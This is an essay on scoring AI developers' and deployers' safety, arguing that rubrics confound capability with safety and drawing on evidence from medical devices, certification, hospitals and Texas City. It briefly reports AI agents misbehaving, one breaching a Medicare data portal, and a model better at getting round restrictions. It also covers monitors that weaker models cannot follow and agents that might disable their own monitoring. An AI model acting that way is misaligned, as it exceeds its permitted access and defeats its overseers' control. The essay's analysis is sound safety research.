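Even well-funded safeguards may cover only some of the risks. The AI Security Institute found that safeguards against biological misuse were often much stronger than those against other kinds of misuse. It has defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested. It also warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the defences around it don't improve too, for instance because a weaker model monitoring it can't follow what it is doing.

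### Level and need

All the measurements so far concern the level of safety that a model or developer has reached. Whether that level is enough depends on how much harm the system could do. METR, for example, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because their capabilities were limited. Suppose that two developers' safeguards, and the safeguards their systems require, can be measured on one scale:

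| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards required | 9 | 5 |
| Safeguards in place | 6 | 4 |
| Score on a rubric that counts safeguards | 6 | 4 |
| Safety margin | −3 | −1 |

Developer A has 6 points of safeguards and Developer B has 4, so a rubric that scores the level of safeguards will rank A first. But A needs 9 points and B needs only 5, which leaves A three points short and B one point short, so B has the better safety margin. A would have to raise its safeguards to 8 points to reduce its shortfall to B's.

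The rubric can also raise A's score when its safeguards fall further behind what its models require. Suppose A adds one point of safeguards but releases a new model that requires two more points. Its score rises from 6 to 7, while its margin falls from −3 to −4.

Comparing levels is sometimes appropriate. If a hospital wants a model only to summarise patients' records and will isolate it from the internet and everything else, the job largely determines which safeguards the model needs. If the job requires 5 points whichever model the hospital picks, A's product has a margin of +1 and B's has −1, so A is the better choice. The ranking by level misleads when a reader uses it to judge whether a developer has its most powerful systems under control, or when a buyer gives the stronger model more freedom because it is stronger.

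Buyers commonly give more capable models more independence. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's independence. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be helpful to someone who checks its work, but it would be unacceptable if nobody did. Suppose a new model makes serious errors half as often as the old one, and a bank responds by letting it approve payments ten times as large without review. If the loss from an error is proportional to the payment, the expected loss per payment is five times what it was.

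Anthropic's model card for Mythos Preview, as quoted in the forum post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, calls the model the best-aligned the company had released, by a significant margin, but also says it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any so far. In a separate risk report, Anthropic explains that Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models, worked more independently and was better at getting round restrictions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats the company's comparison to a careful, experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless beginner because clients follow the experienced guide up harder mountains.

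Anthropic's release of one model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shows how a developer can respond. The company judged that the model needed extra safeguards before public release, so Fable 5 has filters that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer of those restrictions but is available only to a small number of trusted partners. The two versions are equally capable but need different safeguards because different people use them.

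The simple scoring model also covers the general case. If each extra unit of capability (C) requires q extra units of safeguards (S), the margin is S − qC, plus a constant, and its covariance with capability is

r − q

More capable developers therefore have larger margins on average only if q is smaller than r. With r at 0.31, as in the two competitions, that means each unit of capability requires less than about a third of a unit of safeguards. If it required a whole unit, the correlation between capability and the margin would be −0.59. These numbers are illustrative, because resistance to attack is only one part of safety and r may be higher or lower for developers than for models. The value of q is even less certain, but it would have to be quite low for a developer's capability to be a reassuring sign.

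A more capable model will probably make somewhat fewer careless errors and follow rules somewhat better than a less capable one. It may also resist some attacks better than a weaker model from the same developer. But capability is a poor guide to whether a model will behave consistently from one run to the next or resist attacks better than a rival company's model, and it doesn't show whether the developer has enough safeguards for what the model can do.

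## What has been shown to predict safer deployment?

To replace capability with better indicators, a rubric's builders need to know which practices are associated with fewer failures. They need records of failures to find out, and few users of AI publish any. Medicine is a partial exception because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has allowed onto the market and a database of recalls, in which manufacturers withdraw or correct faulty products.

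In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to recall records for *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. Nearly all the devices had been cleared through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require manufacturers to test a device on patients first. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

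Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning neither a trial nor a test on existing patient data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The researchers adjusted for manufacturer type, medical specialty and whether the FDA had cleared the device before 2020. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a validated device had a 4% chance of recall, an unvalidated one would have about a 10% chance.

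The study also provides some evidence on whether bigger, richer firms make safer products. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls, and their devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch too early, and call for more research. Higher sales could also explain the difference, because the researchers did not adjust for how widely hospitals used each device. A company with a large quality department may also find more of its own faults and recall products more readily.

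The link between validation and fewer recalls has a similar weakness, because manufacturers chose whether to run a study. Those that did were probably more careful in other ways too, and those other precautions may have prevented the recalls. A hospital choosing between two products can still treat a missing study as a warning sign. But making studies compulsory may prevent fewer recalls than the link suggests, because a careless company that has to run a study may stay careless about everything else.

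Even the count of recalls is uncertain. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the same FDA list through August 2024 and found 43 recalled devices among 903. Devices with clinical studies also fared better in their unadjusted figures.

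| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The link became much weaker once the researchers accounted for more than 30 characteristics. They estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported problems had a 3.7% chance of being recalled within a year if it had a clinical study, 4.9% if it had none, and 5.4% if the information was missing. The ranges around these estimates overlap almost completely. At any given time, devices with missing information had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which is consistent with no difference.

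This weaker result doesn't refute the earlier one. Some of the characteristics in the newer model are problems that users or manufacturers reported after a device went on sale. If skipping a clinical study leads to such problems, and the problems lead to recalls, then comparing only devices with the same reported problems leaves out part of the harm from skipping the study. The method also shrinks weak associations towards zero to avoid finding patterns in noise.

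Ren, Zheng and colleagues adjusted for whether a device includes hardware, which Lee and colleagues did not. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. If makers of combined devices also run fewer clinical studies, hardware faults could account for some of the link between missing studies and recalls. The two teams studied largely the same devices, so a new sample, perhaps from another country, would be more useful than another analysis of the FDA's list.

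The newer data also give some support for testing a device where people will use it. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with reports of problems in how staff used them or failed to use them as the manufacturer expected, compared with 31 of the other 872 devices. Ren, Zheng and colleagues suggest that these usage problems may arise in settings that differ from the one the device was designed for. According to a review that Healthcare Brew cites, AI programs with strong clinical data before launch "frequently" perform worse in varied real-world settings.

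Both findings are good reasons to test an X-ray program on a hospital's own past patients before using it, as the small hospital did. They don't show how many failures such a test prevents. Measuring that would require comparing hospitals that test locally with similar hospitals that don't. There are also sound reasons to expect staged release, monitoring and rehearsed incident response to help, but researchers have rarely been able to check this against measured failures in working organisations.

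### Why such evidence is scarce

Outside medicine, the main public records of AI failures are databases of news reports. Two papers from 2026 explain why counts from them can mislead: Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. Both separate the count into the same three factors, which can be written as

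recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share recorded

Exposure is how much people use the system. Suppose one bank's agents carry out 2 million tasks a year and make a serious error in one of every 10,000, and the bank records 90% of these errors. A second bank's agents carry out 1 million tasks a year and make a serious error in four of every 10,000, but the bank records only 10% of them. The first bank records 180 serious errors and the second records 40, even though a task is four times as likely to result in a serious error at the second bank.

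News-based databases record an unknown and uneven share of the harm AI causes. Mengesha and colleagues note that these databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse ones. For example, newspapers report fatal crashes but seldom report wrongly frozen bank accounts.

Legal reporting requirements won't fill this gap soon. Reports under the EU's AI Act go to different authorities, and nobody has to combine or publish them. California's SB 53 and a similar law that takes effect in New York in 2027 cover only the most serious incidents at a few developers, and they don't require publication either. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

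They propose comparing trends, because a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. If recorded harm doubles while use triples, harm per use has fallen by a third, provided the share of harm that gets recorded hasn't changed. They would class this as "mitigating", since more people are exposed but each use does less harm, and would class harm that grew faster than use as "escalating". Where the evidence is too weak for even a rough estimate, they recommend giving none.

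Their own example shows how easily the share of harms recorded can change. To estimate how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm when American users seek help with it, they searched the AI Incident Database. They found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person. The 12 entries for 2025 covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations. Six of the 12 concern individuals and three describe safety tests, so nearly all of that total probably comes from the other three, which are composite accounts. One of those three draws on OpenAI's statement about its own users. A company that publishes such a figure can therefore add thousands of harms to the record that would be missing for a rival that never looked.

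Self-driving cars have much better data. Companies that test them on California's public roads must report collisions, and the state has records of the miles driven, so anyone can calculate a collision rate. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with those the AI Incident Database had collected from the news. The database held 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57% of the months and an average reporting delay of 170 days. They concluded that statistical models of incident data can't determine risk on their own and need experts to interpret them. Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, so the researchers had to estimate exposure from the number of "stars" programmers had given deepfake software on GitHub.

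A rubric's builders need both an accurate collision rate for each company and a record of what the company did, such as whether it tried new software on ten cars before installing it on a thousand. Researchers can then compare the rates under different practices.

### When candour looks like danger

Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. A rubric that subtracted a point for each known incident would take 19 points from OpenAI and none from a company that had never examined its agents' logs.

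The 19 cases are real failures, and a buyer should read them, but can learn little about how safe the agents are from the number alone. Nineteen cases in ten million tasks would be a much better record than 19 in ten thousand. A reader would also need to know how thoroughly the company searched, what it counted as misbehaviour, and how many cases it decided not to publish. A second company with no published cases might have excellent agents, poor detection, or a legal department that is reluctant to publish.

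A lack of reported problems can be weak evidence that a medical device is safe. Ren, Zheng and colleagues searched an American database of reported device problems and the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries. Of the 43 devices that manufacturers had recalled, 22 did not appear in either source.

A company that publishes cases and is generally more open than its rivals about its agents can still be slow to warn the people whose data an agent has reached. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

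### Certificates and workplace injuries

Companies in older industries have recorded their failures for decades, often because the law requires it, so researchers can check whether certified organisations have fewer of them. The closest parallel to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, is OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work. Both require an organisation to have certain processes, without requiring any particular result.

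Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with the US government's injury figures for individual workplaces. They found that the workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, which is a selection effect. To separate this from the effect of the certificate, they matched each certified workplace with similar uncertified ones and compared the changes over time:

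effect = (certified after − certified before) − (matched after − matched before)

Suppose both groups start with 5 cases a year per 100 workers. If the matched workplaces improve to 4.5 and the certified ones to 3.6, the effect is −0.9 cases per 100 workers, a fifth of the 4.5 the certified workplaces would otherwise have had. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and those serious enough to make someone change or restrict their work by 24%. According to BSI, a certification company with an interest in the result, the study covered roughly 300 certified workplaces.

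This is the strongest evidence in favour of certificates. An employer can learn from it that adopting the standard probably helps, and a buyer can learn that certified suppliers are safer on average. The average is useful to the buyer even if it only reflects safer firms being more likely to get certified. But the difference might not last if every large customer began to demand the certificate, because careless firms would get one too.

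The selection effect also differs between countries. Among some 5,000 Spanish firms, certification was more common in industries with worse accident records and was only loosely related to accident rates. In six Iranian companies, injuries were no lower in the years when the companies were certified.

The chemical industry gives further reason for doubt. Its Responsible Care programme added certification by outside auditors, and Huan Li and co-authors compared accidents at participating plants with those at similar plants outside the programme, before and after certification was added, between 1995 and 2010. They found no statistically significant effect. Chemical accidents are much rarer than workplace injuries, so they could have missed a moderate benefit, but the result is a reason not to assume that an outside auditor makes a dangerous plant safer.

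A general management certificate seems to reduce injuries less than one designed to prevent them. ISO 9001 covers quality management, so it is closer to the "maturity" that many AI rubrics reward. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted the standard were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, jobs and pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not fall.

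So general maturity brought large commercial benefits and a small safety benefit. The comparison with OHSAS 18001 is rough, because the two studies cover different places and periods. It may also be unfair to ISO 9001, which is mainly meant to ensure that customers get what they ordered. Good quality control might have protected the people who used a manufacturer's products, but neither study counted them.

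That omission matters when applying either result to AI. Factory injuries happen to the factory's own workers on its premises, and someone has to record them. When a bank's agent wrongly freezes an account, it harms a customer who may never learn that software made the decision. Managers would therefore hear about fewer of the failures they were supposed to prevent, so an AI certificate might achieve less than OHSAS 18001.

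### Accredited hospitals

Some hospital outcomes are hard to hide. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) analysed 4.2 million admissions of older patients to 4,400 hospitals. Independent organisations, mostly the Joint Commission, had accredited 3,337 of them. State inspectors had reviewed the other 1,063 hospitals, which were generally smaller, more rural and less likely to have an intensive care unit.

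| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and in patients' ratings were statistically significant. The difference in medical deaths had a p-value of 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the 0.0125 that the researchers had set because they were making four comparisons. If that difference were real and accreditation had caused it, accreditation would prevent one death for every 250 patients, which is not trivial. It is fairer to conclude that accreditation has at most a modest advantage over state inspection than that it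 has no effect.

The study also doesn't show what happens without any inspection. State inspectors arrive unannounced, and hospitals can expect them every year, while the Joint Commission inspects its clients every 18 to 36 months. The US health agency's summary of Lam and colleagues' study suggests that the two kinds of review may have become equally effective. According to the same summary, earlier research found that Joint Commission hospitals did better on measures of care quality. Many of those measures covered processes that the Commission emphasises and checks, so hospitals had good reason to improve them whether or not they mattered most to patients.

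Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, said that big, rich hospitals are more likely to have Joint Commission accreditation and that people assume they have better outcomes, but "it doesn't have a big effect" (quoted in Advisory Board, 2018). This is a warning about accreditation rather than wealth, because the researchers adjusted for hospitals' size, teaching status and location, which removes much of any advantage large hospitals have.

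Other research is more favorable to accreditation. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, covers 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen found positive effects, five found none, and no study concluded that the overall effect was harmful. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* reports that patients in Denmark were less likely to die within 30 days in hospitals that complied closely with the standards than in hospitals that complied poorly, although acute readmissions did not differ. This compares hospitals by how closely they followed the standards, which a certificate alone doesn't show.

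In South Korea, deaths from heart attacks and strokes fell after hospitals gained accreditation, according to *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases*. Treatment for both conditions may have been improving anyway. More informatively, hospitals that met the patient-care criteria had lower mortality than those that did not.

The choice of accreditor seems to matter little for patient safety. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared American hospitals under two accrediting organisations on 24 outcomes, and only deaths from heart failure differed significantly. With 24 comparisons at the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one such difference.

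*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) is the hospital study that best separates safety from capability, because it compared hospitals with themselves. It examined admissions to 1,984 hospitals during visits by the Joint Commission's inspectors and in the three weeks before and after. Patients admitted during a visit were significantly less likely to die within 30 days. After the inspectors left, mortality returned to its earlier level.

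A hospital doesn't acquire better surgeons or scanners for a single week, so the most likely explanation is that staff were more vigilant, although the study didn't identify what they did differently. It also shows why an inspection can make an organisation look better than it usually is, even when nobody knows the date in advance. If a bank's employees respond to AI alarms more quickly during an audit, the auditor will overestimate how quickly they usually respond. Alarm records from the rest of the year would be more representative.

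### Software process maturity

Several researchers have tested whether higher levels of the original Capability Maturity Model were associated with better software. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) studied 30 products from a major IT company and found that higher maturity was associated with higher quality. The extra discipline took effort, but Harter and colleagues found that the company saved more effort by having fewer defects to fix, so on balance it delivered sooner and with less work. *Process Maturity and Software Quality* (Harter and Slaughter, 2000) followed a single firm's products over 12 years.

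An average can hide the most serious defects, because better processes might remove thousands of trivial ones and leave the few that bring a system down. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) tested this in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, using 7,545 defects from projects at a major software company. They report that defects were significantly less likely to be severe at higher process levels. The benefit was larger for big or complex systems and smaller where the requirements were unclear.

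These are the best results for general maturity, and they counter the suspicion that moving up the levels only produces paperwork. However, they come from individual companies, and a company's tools and its programmers' experience tend to improve over the years along with its maturity, so it is hard to be sure that the process caused all of the improvement.

The finding about unclear requirements limits how far the results apply to AI. Developers can recognise a defect in a payroll program because there is a right answer for every employee, but nobody can list in advance every correct reply to a distressed customer. Disciplined processes should still help with the ordinary software around a model, such as access controls, logs and off switches for agents, but they may help less with the model's own behaviour.

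The studies also measured whether organisations planned, documented and checked their work, so the results don't apply to a bank that raises its score on a modern AI maturity model by deploying more agents.

### How far the evidence agrees

| Practice | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical validation of AI medical devices | Recalls | Devices with and without it | Odds 2.8 times as high without it; much weaker link in a later study |
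| OHSAS 18001 | Work injuries and illnesses | Matched workplaces, before and after | 20% fewer |
| Outside certification under Responsible Care | Chemical accidents | Similar plants, before and after | No significant effect |
| ISO 9001 | Work injuries | Matched companies | Slightly lower rate, no fall in total cost |
| Hospital accreditation | Deaths within 30 days | Accredited and state-inspected hospitals | Slightly lower for medical patients, not significant; same for surgery |
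| Software process maturity | Severe defects | Projects at one company | Less likely at higher levels |

Whether a practice is specific to safety doesn't reliably predict whether it works. OHSAS 18001 and ISO 9001 fit the pattern of specific safety practices working and general maturity failing, but the other cases don't. Responsible Care is about chemical safety, yet its certificates had no detectable effect on accidents, while a general model of software process reduced severe defects.

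The clearest gains came where an organisation's activity directly targeted the failure that researchers counted. For example, code review finds software defects, and defects were the outcome measured. In Denmark and South Korea, better outcomes were also associated with actually meeting the standards. For an AI rubric, this favours indicators of what an organisation does to prevent a specific kind of failure, such as testing a program on local data, over a general maturity level or a certificate.

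A rubric could also reasonably give modest weight to general process discipline, since ISO 9001 adopters had slightly fewer injuries and mature software companies had fewer severe defects. But none of these researchers tested indicators like the number of AI patents a bank holds, its partnership with a leading lab or how fast it adopts new models. The evidence for process discipline doesn't support those indicators, even when a rubric groups them all under "maturity".

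These industries also change more slowly than AI. A certificate from last year probably still describes most of what happens on a hospital ward. An AI company may have replaced its models twice since then and given the new ones access to systems the old ones didn't have.

### Texas City

Accurate records can also mislead if they count the wrong kind of failure. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City oil refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

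BP had been paying attention to safety, but an independent panel concluded in 2007 that the company had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for a sign that its process safety was acceptable. The Baker Panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, had examined BP's five US refineries. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls, cuts and vehicle collisions, while process safety concerns keeping dangerous substances inside the pipes and tanks. Handrails and protective gloves reduce personal injuries but don't stop a tower from overflowing.

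A hypothetical refinery shows how improving injury figures can hide a growing risk of disaster. Suppose it has 100 minor injuries a year and a 1% annual chance of an explosion that would kill 15 people. Over several years, managers halve the minor injuries but put off maintenance, and the chance of an explosion rises to 3%. The injury figures will look excellent in almost every year, but expected deaths from explosions will have tripled, from 0.15 to 0.45 a year. Even at the higher risk, the refinery would more likely than not go 20 years without an explosion.

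An AI developer could make the same mistake with better data than BP had. It might count rude replies, wrong answers and unnecessary refusals across millions of conversations, and correctly report that all three were falling. The developer still would not know from those figures whether an agent with access to the company's servers could disable its own monitoring. Similarly, a 20% fall in workplace injuries under OHSAS 18001 would not show that a certified refinery was less likely to explode.

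The panel recommended that BP track process safety separately, using both past incidents and early warnings. Routine alarm test results would be one such warning, since a high-level alarm on the Texas City tower failed to sound as the liquid rose.

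## How can a rubric be tested and repaired?

BP's managers might have found their mistake earlier by asking whether a refinery's injury rate would change if its alarms stopped working. Rubric builders can ask similar questions about their scores. The simplest test requires only a list of the indicators. A better test also requires a measure of capability, and the best requires a record of outcomes as well.

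### One question for each indicator

Reviewers can test a rubric by asking whether each indicator would rise if the organisation became more capable and nothing else changed. If a bank doubles its AI engineers and computing budget while the same managers keep the same priorities, it will soon have more patents and published use cases, but it will still have nobody on the night shift with the authority to switch off an agent.

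| Indicator | Effect of more capability alone | A version that is harder to buy |
|---|---|---|
| AI specialists employed | Raises the score | Share of known serious faults that the bank fixed before launch |
| Safety research papers | Raises the score | Safeguards that the company changed because of its research |
| Incidents per year | Lowers the score, because more people use the system | Serious errors per 10,000 tasks, with a check on how many errors staff record |
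| Someone on every shift can stop an agent | None | No change needed |

Greater capability would lower a score based on a raw count of incidents but raise scores on the other indicators. Rubric builders should therefore look for both kinds of bias.

Sorting the lab index's 37 indicators above was a version of this test. The Future of Life Institute carried over 35 of them from its previous edition. The two new ones concern serious incidents and military use, and money alone would hardly raise a company's score on either.

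The test takes an afternoon, but it relies on judgement, so two people should sort the indicators separately and compare their answers. If both put 9 of the 37 in one group and 14 in each of two others, they would agree on about 13 by chance. Agreement on 15 would be little better than that, while agreement on 30 would be reassuring.

### Comparing the total with capability

Builders can next correlate the rubric's total score with a measure of capability, as Ren and colleagues did for safety benchmarks. They recommend reporting this correlation for new safety benchmarks, and publishers of governance rubrics could do the same. The capability measure has to come from outside the rubric, and builders should choose it before they see the result.

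Spending can serve as the measure of capability if nothing better is available. Ren and colleagues also compared benchmarks with the compute used to train each model. MT-Bench's correlation with training compute was 79.8%, about the same as its correlation with capability. For a bank, the nearest equivalents to training compute might be its AI payroll or computing bill.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite the 81.5% correlation between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university admission tests. A governance rubric that correlated this strongly with AI spending would be hard to tell apart from a measure of spending.

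Small samples make this test unreliable. Wang and colleagues compared models' general knowledge with how often they recognised a safe record as safe. The correlation was 0.85 for the first nine models but 0.16 when the sample grew to 20. Even with 50 banks, the correlation of 0.69 between talent and transparency in Evident's index is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.8.

Only outcomes can show whether a high correlation means that capable organisations really are safer.

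### Holding capability constant

The most demanding test is whether the score predicts outcomes among equally capable organisations. Let x be the correlation between the score and the outcome, y the correlation between the score and capability, and z the correlation between capability and the outcome. If the relationships are roughly linear, the correlation that remains once capability is held constant is

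partial correlation = (x − yz) / √((1 − y²)(1 − z²))

Suppose the outcome is a low rate of serious errors, so that higher is safer, and that x is 0.5, y is 0.8 and z is 0.6. Then

(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.64)(1 − 0.36)) = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04

The rubric's publisher could truthfully report a correlation of 0.5 with safer outcomes, but a score that reflected capability this closely would reach 0.48 even if it contained no other information about outcomes. Someone who already knows how capable the organisations are would therefore learn almost nothing more about outcomes from this rubric. If the rubric's correlation with capability were only 0.3, the same 0.5 correlation with safer outcomes would leave a partial correlation of 0.42 after controlling for capability.

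A poor measure of capability makes a rubric look better than it is. If random error accounted for a fifth of the variation in measured capability, y would fall to about 0.72 and z to about 0.54. The partial correlation would then be 0.20 instead of 0.04, because the calculation would remove only part of capability's influence.

Wang and colleagues ran this test on agent safety benchmarks, measuring capability by scores on general knowledge and science questions. One outcome was success at simulated customer service, which had a correlation of 0.60 with capability. After they controlled for capability, no safety score had a detectable link with success, and the strongest correlation was −0.23. Another outcome was whether models avoided blackmail and leaks in invented scenarios. With the same control, the safety scores' correlations with this outcome ranged from 0.04 to 0.37, and none was statistically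 significant.

Results like these can't settle much, because a study of about 19 models would probably detect only a very strong link. The table gives the smallest partial correlation that a study would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Organisations or models | Smallest partial correlation the study would probably detect |
|---|---|
| 9, as in the lab index | 0.85 |
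| 19, as in most of these comparisons | 0.62 |
| 50, as in the bank index | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.20 |

Critics are therefore right that there are too few AI developers for statistics on the lab index. Builders can get more data by comparing products, releases or branches instead of companies, although two products from one company aren't independent cases because they share managers and tools. They can also follow the same organisations before and after a change. If neither is possible, it is better to rely on the indicator test, which needs no sample, than to publish a correlation from nine companies.

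A more fundamental objection is that holding capability constant may also remove the effect of real safety work. If every bank that hires AI engineers also hires people to check their models, the numbers of engineers and checkers will rise together. The formula then removes the part of the score that rises with capability, even if the checkers prevented most of the errors.

This is a good reason to report the plain correlation as well as the partial one. It is also a reason to leave safety staff out of the capability measure. Evident's talent ranks would not leave them out, because they include the people who check models.

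Some useful information remains when capability is held constant. Wang and colleagues later tested a larger group of models and compared the seven developers that had at least three each. After they adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how models ranked on avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half on resisting jailbreaks. These shares are rough because each developer contributed only a few models, but they suggest that developers differ in ways a safety rubric could try to measure.

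### What to give credit for

The simplest repair is to publish separate scores for capability and safety. Firm A would get 9 for capability and 3 for safety, and Firm B would get 4 and 8. The publisher would lose the single ranking that newspapers and busy buyers want, and some readers will average the two numbers themselves. Separate scores also don't help if the safety score still includes indicators that a firm can raise by spending money.

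For those indicators, builders can tighten the conditions by giving credit for a partnership or benchmark only if it changed a release decision, for example if a bad result led the developer to delay a model or add a filter. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has no procedure that connects a breached danger threshold to a deployment decision. Under this rule, xAI's tests would earn no credit until it had such a procedure.

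The rule is unfair to a careful developer whose models pass every test, because the results never require it to change a decision. Such a developer could earn credit for writing down the pass mark before the test and naming someone with the power to enforce it. Even the leading labs would need to do more to meet the second condition. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

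Builders can also give more points for a safeguard's tested performance than for documents about it. A written shutdown procedure might earn one point, records of regular drills two, and success in an unannounced drill five. Testing takes much more work than reading policies. An assessor would need to plant about 250 harmful actions at each company to distinguish reliably between a monitor that catches 85% of them and one that catches 75%.

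The assessor also has to count false alarms, because a monitor that flags everything will catch every harmful action. On the R-Judge benchmark, OpenAI's o3-mini correctly identified 97% of safe records, more than any other model tested, but its headline score of 0.70 barely beat that of a program that labels every record unsafe. Wang and colleagues also averaged each model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe ones. By that measure, o3-mini scores 0.76 and the program 0.5.

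### Minimum scores

None of this stops a strength from cancelling a weakness in the total. Under a minimum rule, an organisation's score is its lowest result on the indicators that matter most:

score = the lower of "rehearsed incident response" and "authority to stop a release"

Firm A led Firm B by 6.6 to 5.6 on the plain average, but now Firm A scores 3 and Firm B scores 8. Firm A can't improve its position by finding a more famous partner.

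The OECD describes a milder option, the geometric mean, which multiplies the n indicators together and takes the nth root. This makes it harder for strengths to offset weaknesses but doesn't prevent it. Across all five indicators, Firm A would still win, with a geometric mean of 5.8 to Firm B's 5.3. But Firm A would have a stronger incentive to improve safety. Raising one of its safety indicators from 3 to 4 would add 0.34 to its score, while raising its partnership indicator from 9 to 10 would add only 0.12. With a plain average, each would add 0.2.

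Car safety ratings already use minimum scores. *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) explains how Euro NCAP, the European testing programme, rates new cars in four areas: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. After a two-year introduction, a car will need at least 80% in every area for five stars, 70% for four, and so on down to 40% for one. A car with 95% in the first three areas and 45% for post-crash safety would get one star, despite a weighted average of 90%. Euro NCAP uses the weights only to choose the best cars of the year.

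It also has rules for particular dangers. A car that otherwise qualifies for five stars gets no more than four if a crash test produces a red rating for, say, the driver's head and neck. An AI rubric could similarly cap the grade of any company where nobody can stop an agent, however well the company does on everything else.

When a rubric sets minimum scores, a tiny shortfall in one area can lower the overall rating. Euro NCAP rounds down, so a car with 79.9% in one area counts as having 79% and can lose its fifth star. To make the ratings more stable, Euro NCAP allows up to five surplus points from one area to cover a shortfall in a neighbouring one, but never for post-crash safety.

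A minimum also depends on whichever indicator the assessor happened to mark most harshly. Suppose a firm deserves 7 on every indicator and the assessor's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of one point. The firm's lowest mark will average about 6.4 with two indicators and 5.5 with ten. Builders should therefore set minimums for a few indicators they can measure well.

### Requirements that rise with capability

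A fixed minimum would demand the same safeguards from a hospital with one X-ray program as from a bank with hundreds of payment agents. Builders can instead make the requirement depend on capability:

safeguards required = base + q × capability

As before, q is the number of extra safeguard points that each point of capability requires. With a base of 1 and a q of 0.5, Firm A needs 5.5 points of safeguards and has 3, while Firm B needs 3 and has 8. The rubric would then report each firm's safety margin rather than its level of safeguards.

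Risk managers in other industries use a similar idea. Stelling and colleagues describe pairs of thresholds, one for danger and one for protection. For instance, if a model's score on a hacking test reaches a certain level, the company's defences must reach a matching level. If they can't, the company pauses development or deployment. Stelling and colleagues recommend leaving some room for error, because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly.

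The numbers are hard to choose because nobody has measured q, and developers have made little progress on their own thresholds. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Even a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score only 39% for risk analysis, lower than for any of the other three headings. Until there is better evidence, a rubric's builders should publish the q they chose and show how the ranking changes with other values.

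### Revising the weights

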